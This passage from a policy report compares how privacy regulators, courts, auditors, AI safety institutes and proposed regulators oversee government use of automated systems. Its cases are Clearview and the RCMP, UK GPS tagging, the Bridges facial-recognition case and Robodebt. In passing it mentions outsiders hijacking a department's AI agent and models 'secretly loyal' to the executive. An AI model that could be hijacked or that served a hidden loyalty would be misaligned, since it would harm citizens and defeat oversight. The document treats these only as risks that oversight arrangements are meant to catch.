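A privacy regulator starts from a legal rule, so it can find that an agency broke the law, which an auditor usually cannot do. In October 2019 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) began using Clearview AI, an American service that had copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet. An officer could upload a picture of an unknown person and get back matching images with links to their sources.

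The RCMP at first told Canada's privacy commissioner that it was not using Clearview, then admitted in early 2020 that it was. It said it had used the service mainly to find child victims of sexual abuse. The commissioner investigated and found that the RCMP could not properly account for the vast majority of its searches.

In June 2021 the commissioner ruled that the RCMP had broken the Privacy Act. Clearview had collected the photographs unlawfully, and a federal body could not lawfully collect personal information from a company that had no right to it. The RCMP argued that the act did not require it to check how a supplier had obtained its data.

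The commissioner had the power to investigate and recommend but could not order a federal institution to comply. The RCMP still agreed to train its officers and review new technologies before using them, and it set up a central programme for these reviews. The searches had already stopped before the ruling, when Clearview withdrew from Canada in July 2020 during the investigation. In 2024 the commissioner criticised the RCMP again for not checking thoroughly enough whether another online surveillance tool drew on lawfully collected data.

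### A British order about ankle tags

The UK's Information Commissioner can issue binding orders to government departments. In June 2022 the Home Office began a pilot that fitted GPS tags to up to 600 people who had arrived in Britain by unauthorised routes and were on immigration bail. The tags recorded their location around the clock, and such data can reveal someone's religion, health or friendships. The tags did not depend on AI, but the case shows what the regulator can do about state monitoring.

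Privacy International, a campaign group, complained in August 2022. In March 2024 the commissioner found that the Home Office had not properly assessed how intrusive the tracking was or whether a less intrusive measure would have worked. The commissioner ordered the department to rewrite its policies on who could see the data and the explanation it gave the people it had tracked, and warned that any future scheme on the same basis would break the law.

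The pilot had ended three months before the order, so the order protected the data the Home Office still held and may have deterred a repeat, but it did not shorten the time anyone wore a tag. The regulator issued it 21 months after the pilot began and 19 months after the complaint, although the technology was fairly simple.

### Bridges and the Cardiff cameras

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was Christmas shopping in Cardiff in December 2017 when South Wales Police were scanning faces in the street. He was near the cameras again at a protest the following March. Supported by the campaign group Liberty, he asked the courts to review whether the police's use of the cameras was lawful. He lost in the High Court in 2019 and won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020, 32 months after the first scan.

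The court found three faults:

- The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference with privacy was not "in accordance with the law".
- The force's data protection impact assessment was deficient, because it wrongly assumed that the scheme did not infringe the right to privacy.
- The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as equality law required.

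The third finding matters most for governments that buy AI. The manufacturer would not reveal the details of its training data, for commercial reasons. The judges accepted that this might be understandable but held that the police still had to meet their own duty and could not delegate it to a supplier. A British department that buys a chatbot or a fraud model has the same duty.

Although Bridges won on other grounds, the court rejected his argument that the scans were disproportionate and did not ban live facial recognition. The force stopped live scans but had resumed them by 2023, with tighter rules on watchlists and locations. It also joined the Metropolitan Police in commissioning a test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference in accuracy by race or sex at the settings the police planned to use,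 but more false matches for black people at a lower threshold. The judgment therefore led to a proper test, which gave the police a reason to keep the threshold high.

More than five years later, in December 2025, the Home Office was still consulting on a dedicated legal framework for police facial recognition.

### The arithmetic behind Robodebt

Robodebt, a scheme the Australian government started in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits, shows how much damage a government can do with automation that contains no modern AI. Its central calculation was simple division, and no part of it learned from data.

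Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office's data usually showed only what someone had earned over a longer period, often a year. Robodebt divided that total evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual income.

Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar the recipient earns above A$200 in that fortnight. A woman with no earnings receives the full benefit for the first half of the year, then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. She has claimed correctly and owes nothing.

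The tax office's record shows that she earned A$26,000 for the year. The system divides this by 26 and assigns her an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. At that income, her benefit should have been A$400 lower in each of those 13 fortnights, so the system calculates a debt of A$5,200. Averaging is accurate for people with a steady wage but fails for students, casual workers and people who move in and out of work, who make up a large share of claimants.

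Officials had compared benefit and tax records for years, but had usually contacted employers or checked payslips before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, staff no longer did most of this work, and recipients had to disprove an averaged income figure, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. If they did not reply or could not find the evidence, the government used the average to calculate their debt. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

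### Why the legal warnings failed

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that averaging did not fit legislation based on fortnightly income. Policy staff thought the law would have to change. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payment agency Centrelink, wanted the savings, and the proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 left out both the use of averaging and the need for new legislation.

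The warning was confidential, and nobody was required to share it outside the two departments. The Royal Commission later found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office about the legal position when he investigated complaints in 2017. In his report, the Ombudsman asked for clearer letters and fairer treatment but did not declare the scheme unlawful. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging had no proper legal basis, but the Department of Social Services left the advice as a draft.

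From 2017, tribunals also ruled against individual debts. Their first-level decisions were not public, and the government did not appeal, so no higher court had to rule on averaging. The government could cancel one person's debt and keep using the same method for everyone else.

That stopped working when Deanna Amato, with help from Victoria Legal Aid, continued her case in the Federal Court after the government cancelled her debt. The Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that the scheme was unlawful. The government stopped relying on averaging in November, more than four years after the first debts, and a week later conceded in court that Amato's debt was invalid. It announced refunds in May 2020. A class action settlement added A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

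### What the Royal Commission asked for, and the position in 2026

A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, could compel witnesses and documents. It reported in July 2023 and described Robodebt as "crude and cruel". Two of its 57 recommendations dealt with automated decisions in general.

Recommendation 17.1 was that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. Under this recommendation, people should have a clear way to seek a review. Departments should explain in plain language when and how they automate decisions, and publish the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. Recommendation 17.2 was that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical aspects and fairness.

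The government accepted both. Almost three years later, in its response to a Senate inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) said that the Attorney-General's Department was still developing the framework. It did not name a body to do the monitoring and auditing, and it confirmed that the safety institute will not be a regulator.

From 10 December 2026, government agencies and companies covered by Australia's Privacy Act will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions they substantially automate and what personal information they use in those decisions. A benefit recipient could learn from the policy that Centrelink calculates some debts automatically, but not how it calculated hers. The government is still considering whether to give people a right to request that explanation.

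The gap matters in practice because automation has continued. In October 2025 the information commissioner's office reviewed how 23 agencies disclose automated decisions and concluded that they could be more open, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. In the same year a senator questioned Centrelink's parent agency, Services Australia, about trials of AI on its backlog of potential debts. Information Age's *Centrelink defends AI pilots* reports that the agency's chief executive replied that it was "a long, long way" from using the models in earnest. In its current statement, which ANU Cybernetics keeps on file, the agency says it does not use AI to process claims.

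The ANAO is auditing how Services Australia manages Centrelink's automated decisions. According to *Management of Centrelink automated decision-making*, the audit will examine oversight and risk management, how the agency has carried out selected projects, and whether the decisions are transparent and subject to quality checks. The ANAO invited evidence from the public until July 2026. The audit overlaps with recommendation 17.2, but the recommendation envisaged a body that would do ongoing monitoring rather than a single examination.

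### Late, short of engineers and sometimes shut out

| Case | Power used | First harm to correction | What the agency changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCMP and Clearview | Investigation and non-binding recommendations | 9 months until searches stopped; 20 until the ruling | Training and reviews of new technology |
| Home Office GPS tags | Binding enforcement notice | 21 months, after the pilot had ended | Ordered to rewrite data policies and notices |
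| South Wales Police | Judicial review | 32 months | Tighter rules and a bias test |
| Robodebt | Federal Court case, followed by a class action and Royal Commission | More than 4 years | Ended averaging and refunded debts |

The audits do not fit in this table because the auditors looked for weak controls rather than starting from an identified victim. Not needing a victim is also the main advantage of audits. The tax office's auditors could point out missing ethics assessments before anyone had shown that a model treated taxpayers unfairly, whereas a court needs a claimant who knows about the system, has a legal argument and can afford to continue. Bridges knew because he noticed a marked police van, but someone delayed by a hidden risk score may never find out.

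Legal powers were decisive only in some of these cases. The RCMP changed its procedures after a recommendation it disputed, while the binding British order came too late to affect the pilot. Robodebt ended because the government could not settle quietly with one claimant. For a system that is still running, a power to suspend it during an investigation would often be more useful than a stronger final ruling.

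Audit offices often lack technical staff. GAO is the best placed of the three, with a science and technology team that includes an Innovation Lab, and its *AI Strategy* (2026) makes an "AI-ready workforce" one of five pillars. In 2021 it also published a framework of questions and procedures for auditing AI, covering governance, data, performance and monitoring. The British and Australian offices are still learning to test systems directly. Some reformers want to give an audit office its own power to test models, because a right to demand records does not guarantee access to a supplier's model. The shortage of technical staff matters less in cases like Robodebt, where a lawyer and an accountant could have found the fault in an afternoon if someone had shown them the scheme's method.

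National security limits what auditors, privacy regulators and courts can see or report. GAO cannot sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. British data protection law has an exemption for national security. In Australia the Attorney-General can keep parts of an audit out of the public version, and did so in 2018 with an audit of the army's Hawkei vehicles. These limits exist for good reasons, but they apply to some of the AI systems that could do the most harm.

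There is no public sign that any of these bodies drew on an AI safety institute. In most cases the reason is timing. The Bridges judgment, the RCMP ruling and the end of Robodebt all came before the first institute existed, and the Australian audit came before Australia had one. Timing does not explain the more recent American and British work. For its 2025 report, GAO interviewed a deputy director from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, not from the US centre, which NIST also houses. For its privacy report, GAO assembled its own panel of experts. The NAO's strategy says that partners will help it build its skills, but it does not name them or mention the UK institute. The nearest example of a government laboratory supplying the missing technical evidence is the National Physical Laboratory's test of police facial recognition, which the police commissioned after losing in court.

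## Assigning the work: possible arrangements and how each fails

A government that wants proper tests before a lawsuit forces them has to decide in advance who will carry them out and who can act on the results. It could:

- give its AI safety institute legal power over agencies;
- have the institute test systems for other overseers;
- let a central digital authority approve AI before agencies use it;
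- put an evaluator in the legislature or the national audit office;
- create a separate AI regulator.

The table compares these arrangements. The entries are judgements about how each would work if a government set it up competently.

| Arrangement | Technical skill | Access | Independence | Power over agencies | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute as overseer | High for models, low for public services | Strong, if a statute grants it | Low, unless the statute also protects it from ministers | Whatever the statute gives | A few systems a year |
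| Institute as tester for others | High for models, low for public services | Good for models; needs the other overseer's help to get agency records | Depends on the overseer that publishes the result | None | Shared models and a few hard cases |
| Central digital authority | Moderate | Good | Low | Can refuse approval or money | Most civilian agencies |
| Legislature or audit office | Low to moderate | Strong for records, weak for suppliers' models | High | Publicity | A sample, after the event |
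| Separate regulator | Has to be built up | Strong, if the law covers public bodies | Moderate to high | Can order changes or a stop | Whatever the law includes |

### Giving the institute legal power

If an institute with legal power discovered that an outsider could hijack a department's AI agent, it could order the department to take the agent offline the same day. No other arrangement gives one body both the technical skill and the power to act.

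The current British and American proposals do not go this far. In January 2025 the British government said it would soon consult on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025). It also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing (Radmore, *Government responds on governance of AI*). By November 2026 Britain still had no law on frontier AI safety, and the institute had no statutory footing. In a September 2026 letter to the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) committed only to "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

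American lawmakers have got further. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put the US centre into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum for 2026. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, slightly more than the UK institute's budget. He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need.

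A statute would stop a Commerce Secretary from closing the centre unilaterally. But Roll Call mentions no provision that would let the centre inspect another agency's AI.

Obernolte has also drafted a wider framework with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would give existing federal programmes a basis in law and override state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thinks the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Overriding state laws is likely to be much more contentious than the centre's legal status, so combining the two could delay both.

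In November, lawmakers proposed a bipartisan bill to create a review board for cyber and AI incidents, as well as safeguards for federal AI agents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Of these American proposals, the safeguards are the most clearly aimed at the government's own use of AI. Any bill not passed before the present Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats then take over the majority (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*), so sponsors may have to negotiate again.

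Even with a statute, an institute that answers to ministers would be judging the government it belongs to. Legislators could make it independent, but they would then be creating something close to a new regulator, staffed with people hired to test frontier models. An early sign of trouble would be late evaluations of new models as casework grows. Another would be a year of inspections with no adverse findings about the institute's parent department.

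### What the Commons committee recommended

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee attributes the UK institute's success to companies' voluntary cooperation and the institute's access to talent, and asks ministers to protect both. But the committee argues that cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

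The committee recommends ways to close ten gaps in the British system. There is, for example, no statutory power to get access to models, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee would leave decisions about acceptable risk to the government, which is accountable to Parliament. Ministers would therefore decide whether to stop a model, informed by the institute's findings.

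Twelve days later, the Prime Minister included independent verification in his four principles for international talks. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies' laboratories. Byrne, who chairs the committee, told him that the principles echoed many in its report.

The ten gaps the committee identified concern companies and their models, and do not directly cover a department's own use of AI. The committee's proposed statutory duty to prevent harm would also apply to developers. Its proposed framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies, could help a benefit claimant more, but only if the eventual law also bound government departments. Statutory access would help departments indirectly, because the institute could test a model used by several departments without first getting the developer's agreement.

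### Would companies stop cooperating?

The usual argument against giving an institute regulatory power is that it would lose the access companies now give it voluntarily. Companies let testers attack unreleased models partly because the testers cannot punish them for what they find. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes making the UK institute an independent arm's-length body but opposes turning it into a regulator. Taylor (2026) describes the institute in *The UK's AI Security Institute* as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

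American aviation gives the argument some support. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses and disciplines pilots, invited them to report safety problems. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to an agency that could suspend them, so in 1976 the FAA arranged for NASA, which had no power over them, to collect the reports and remove the names. NASA still runs the scheme today.

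But the access companies give voluntarily has been unreliable even without any threat of punishment. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that MPs were worried by claims that the UK institute could not get some of the pre-release access developers had promised at Bletchley Park. Its testers lost access again in September 2026, after the White House intervened. Companies also influence what the public sees. In his exchange with the Prime Minister, Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator published about the company's use of AI for safety.

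A statutory right of access would not depend on companies' goodwill, but British law has limited reach because, as the Commons committee acknowledges, firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make access a condition of selling in Britain, but a company might then release its models there later. In September, such a law would have left the companies facing conflicting demands from two governments. Some companies might still accept it, since Burnham told MPs that people in the industry had said intervention was needed.

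An institute with power only over agencies would probably lose much less access to companies' models than one with power over the companies too. Suppose it could order a department to suspend an AI agent but had no power over the company that supplied the model. The company would not be fined, but it might lose a contract, so it would have some reason to be less open about the model's weaknesses. However, the government, as the customer, can write testing rights into the contract.

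Recent American experience is weak evidence for this view. Within three months of agreeing to help with federal procurement testing, the US centre had new agreements with three developers. Its link with purchasing evidently did not deter the developers, although the centre cannot block a purchase.

One conflict would remain if a company told the institute in confidence about a flaw in a model that departments already use. Acting on the information might make the company share less next time, but keeping quiet would leave the departments exposed. The institute and the company could agree in advance that the institute may warn departments about serious flaws while keeping the technical details secret. Departments would probably cut back on what they share more than companies would, because departments would be the ones facing orders.

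### Having the institute test for other overseers

An institute that only tests AI systems avoids most of these problems. A privacy regulator investigating a police force, or an auditor examining a benefits agency, would ask it a technical question and then decide what the answer meant for the people affected.

A laboratory can be influential without having power over anyone. In 2019 NIST, the agency that now houses the US centre, published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers. When the algorithms checked whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for African American and Asian faces as for white faces. NIST could not order any police force to change its software, but the results let buyers compare products and gave critics figures to cite.

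If the institutes test government systems only on request, the danger is that nobody will ask them to. Auditors and privacy regulators have shown no public sign of using the institutes, and a department that commissions its own test can keep the question narrow. It might ask whether a model summarises letters accurately but not whether an outsider could hijack it.

The law could instead give named overseers the right to put questions to the institute, with a deadline for its answers and a limit on the staff time they can use. Setting aside six specialists would take about 3 per cent of the UK institute's staff but 10 per cent of the US centre's. The overseer that asked the question should publish the answer, so that the institute's minister could not withhold it.

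Private firms could do more of the routine work. The Tony Blair Institute wants the UK institute to support assessments by outside testers, and the Commons committee hopes Britain can export AI assurance. But a firm has a reason to please the department that chooses and pays it, so the overseer should choose the firm.

This arrangement is failing if a year passes without any regulator or auditor citing an institute's test in a decision, or if departments commission most of the tests themselves and publish only the favourable results.

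### A central digital authority that can refuse approval

A central digital authority can act before an AI system harms anyone, and it already knows how agencies buy and run technology. To do more than collect forms, it needs control over something agencies want, such as money. From 2010, British departments needed the Cabinet Office's approval for large technology spending. The Government Digital Service used this control to change or stop projects before departments signed contracts.

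An agency can relabel a high-impact system more easily than it can hide a large invoice. But spending controls miss AI added through updates to software the agency already pays for, so the authority controlling spending would still need a register of AI uses.

The authority's main weakness is that it belongs to the government it checks, and often has to promote AI as well. Defenders fairly point out that someone has to make hundreds of routine decisions quickly, and auditors and judges cannot. That is a good reason to let the authority approve office tools on its own. For systems that affect people's money or liberty, someone outside government should be able to reopen its decisions and check a sample of the uses that agencies have classed as low-risk.

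The approval rate is a poor guide to whether the arrangement is working. A rate near 100 per cent may mean that agencies prepare well or that reviewers approve the forms without reading them. It is more worrying if the total number of AI uses doubles while the number classed as high-risk falls.

### An evaluator that answers to the legislature

The Foundation for American Innovation wants an evaluator that answers to Congress because it doubts that the executive branch would look for AI models secretly loyal to the executive. The argument is just as strong for ordinary AI systems, and much of the work of evaluating them requires no frontier expertise.

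In the invented benefits system described earlier, officials refuse 2,450 correct claims. If they also refuse all 16,000 wrong claims that the system flags, 13 per cent of their refusals are mistakes.

An auditor who reopened 400 refusals at random would expect to find about 53 mistakes, and could report that the true rate was probably between 10 and 17 per cent. At two hours a file, the review would take one person about five months. Only about 50 of the files would come from the group that suffers more false alarms, which is too few for a precise estimate. The auditor could instead draw 200 files from that group and 200 from everyone else. Samples of that size would clearly show the expected difference in wrongful refusal rates, which is 30 per cent for the group and 11 per cent for everyone else.

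Audits come too late to help the people whose files they examine, though regular sampling would at least catch errors within months. An audit office may also be unable to test a supplier's model, but it can borrow specialists to do so if a law or contract gives them access.

Legislators can also lose interest in technical advice. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995, after control of Congress changed hands. An evaluator inside an audit office is safer from losing its funding, because the legislature needs the audit office's other work.

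The evaluator is failing if it keeps counting policies and committees in its reports but never examines a decision about a person. It is also a bad sign if a supplier refuses access and faces no consequences.

### A separate AI regulator

A regulator outside the ministries can be independent and still have the power to order changes. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million over its handling of childcare benefits. Among other things, the administration had used applicants' nationality in a system that automatically marked some applications as risky. The fine only moved public money from one part of the state to another, so the finding that the practice was unlawful mattered more. A power to suspend systems would be more useful to a regulator of government than a power to fine.

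On 10 November 2026 Australia proposed an AI safety regulator for frontier companies. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and notify the government quickly of incidents (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026). They would also have to identify and manage serious risks (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026) and keep disclosing their safety frameworks (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*).

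The government has promised significant penalties but given no details. It has set no date for introducing the legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The regulator would presumably use the Australian institute's technical advice.

This would help a department that buys a frontier model, because someone other than the supplier would have evaluated it. But the announced duties apply to companies, not to the department. Extending them to government would not be enough, because the proposal covers only the most advanced models. A benefits department's risk-scoring system is rarely one of those, and Robodebt used no AI. A law on government AI should start from how a decision affects a person, as Canada's directive does.

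The UK Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) comes closer, covering public authorities as well as businesses. Its examples include profiling prisoners and scanning faces in public places. The committee found that many regulators deal with some of the harms but no single body coordinates them. According to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026), it wants a new oversight body "with teeth" that covers the whole AI supply chain. According to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026), its 20 recommendations would put duties on both developers and the organisations that use their systems. The government's reply was due by mid-November.

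Ministers have little reason to create a regulator that can switch off their own programmes, and they can exempt themselves when they draft the law. But they have accepted such limits before, as British data protection law binds government departments. Giving the existing privacy regulator more engineers and the power to suspend systems might also be quicker than starting a new body. The first sign of this arrangement failing would be a broad exemption for public bodies in the bill, and a later one would be enforcement actions against companies only.

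### Dividing the work for three uses

The allocation below is the author's reasoning, and no government divides the work in exactly this way. It assumes a country mostly keeps its existing bodies but gives a regulator the power to suspend a public body's AI system during an investigation. Policing and defence have separate rows because much defence work is secret.

| Use | Who tests | Who approves | Who audits | Who can stop it | What is published |
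|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff assistant | Institute tests the model once; each agency tests it on its own work | Central digital authority approves the product; each agency approves its uses | Agency's internal auditors; national audit office occasionally | Agency head; central authority for all agencies | Permitted uses, test summary, serious incidents |
| Benefit-claim ranking | Agency's statisticians, with outside statisticians repeating the analysis | Central digital authority, after an impact assessment | National audit office, including a sample of refusals | Agency head; regulator; courts | Impact assessment, error rates by group, changes to the threshold, audit results |
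| Police face matching | National measurement laboratory, with the institute's help if needed | Independent commissioner | Police inspectorate and privacy regulator | Head of the force; regulator; courts | Where and when police use it, faces scanned, false matches, watchlist rules |
| Defence tool | Military testers and security-cleared institute specialists | Defence minister, after legal review | Security-cleared auditors, who report to a closed committee of legislators | Commander or minister; legislature, by withholding money | Number and types of systems, general audit findings |

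The main danger with the staff assistant is a fault in a model that many departments share, so it makes sense for the institute to do most of the difficult testing. For the same reason, the central authority needs the power to switch the product off everywhere at once.

The institute has its smallest role in benefit-claim ranking. It could review the method for measuring false alarms, but the important evidence is in the department's own files. The department should not approve the system alone, because it gains from wrongful refusals and may be in a hurry to launch. Requiring the central authority to answer within, say, 30 days would prevent an indefinite delay.

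Suppose the monthly figures then show that flags on older claimants have doubled and that most are wrong. The department would have to tell the regulator, which could suspend the ranking. The regulator should also specify in any suspension order what happens to waiting claims, because otherwise the order could stop payments to the people it was meant to protect. For example, the department might go back to checking a random sample and pay everyone else on time.

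For police face matching, an independent commissioner would approve each force's rules on watchlists and locations before any scan. The force would remain legally responsible for checking the software for bias, even if someone else ran the test. This is stricter than the process for benefits because a false match can lead to an immediate stop in the street, and most people the cameras scan are not suspected of anything.

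The defence arrangement is the weakest because the minister who wants the tool also approves it, and the public sees very little. The UK, Japan, Canada and Australia are parties to a treaty that requires legal reviews of new weapons, and the United States conducts them under its own policy. But these reviews focus on whether a weapon is lawful, and many defence AI tools, such as those that summarise intelligence, are not weapons. The most valuable addition would be security-cleared auditors who can examine individual systems.

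### Where other priorities lead

If faster adoption matters most, departments could approve their own claim-ranking systems and rely on audits to catch mistakes. Systems would launch sooner, but more claims would be wrongly refused before anyone noticed a fault. This arrangement would be easier to defend for systems whose errors officials can fully reverse within a few days.

If the concern is that a government might misuse AI to keep power, the testing of shared models should move to an evaluator that answers to the legislature. The evaluator would need a legal right to the models' weights and training data, and several years to recruit staff. In the meantime, the legislature could require the institute to send it the same test results that ministers receive.

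A reader who thinks frontier models pose the greatest danger may consider even six specialists too many to divert from studying them. The institute could warn departments about serious faults and leave everything else to private testers and the national measurement laboratory.

A country with a small institute may not be able to fill every role in the table. Canada, for example, could rely on British and American evaluations of models that those countries also use, and spend its own money on bilingual testing of government systems.
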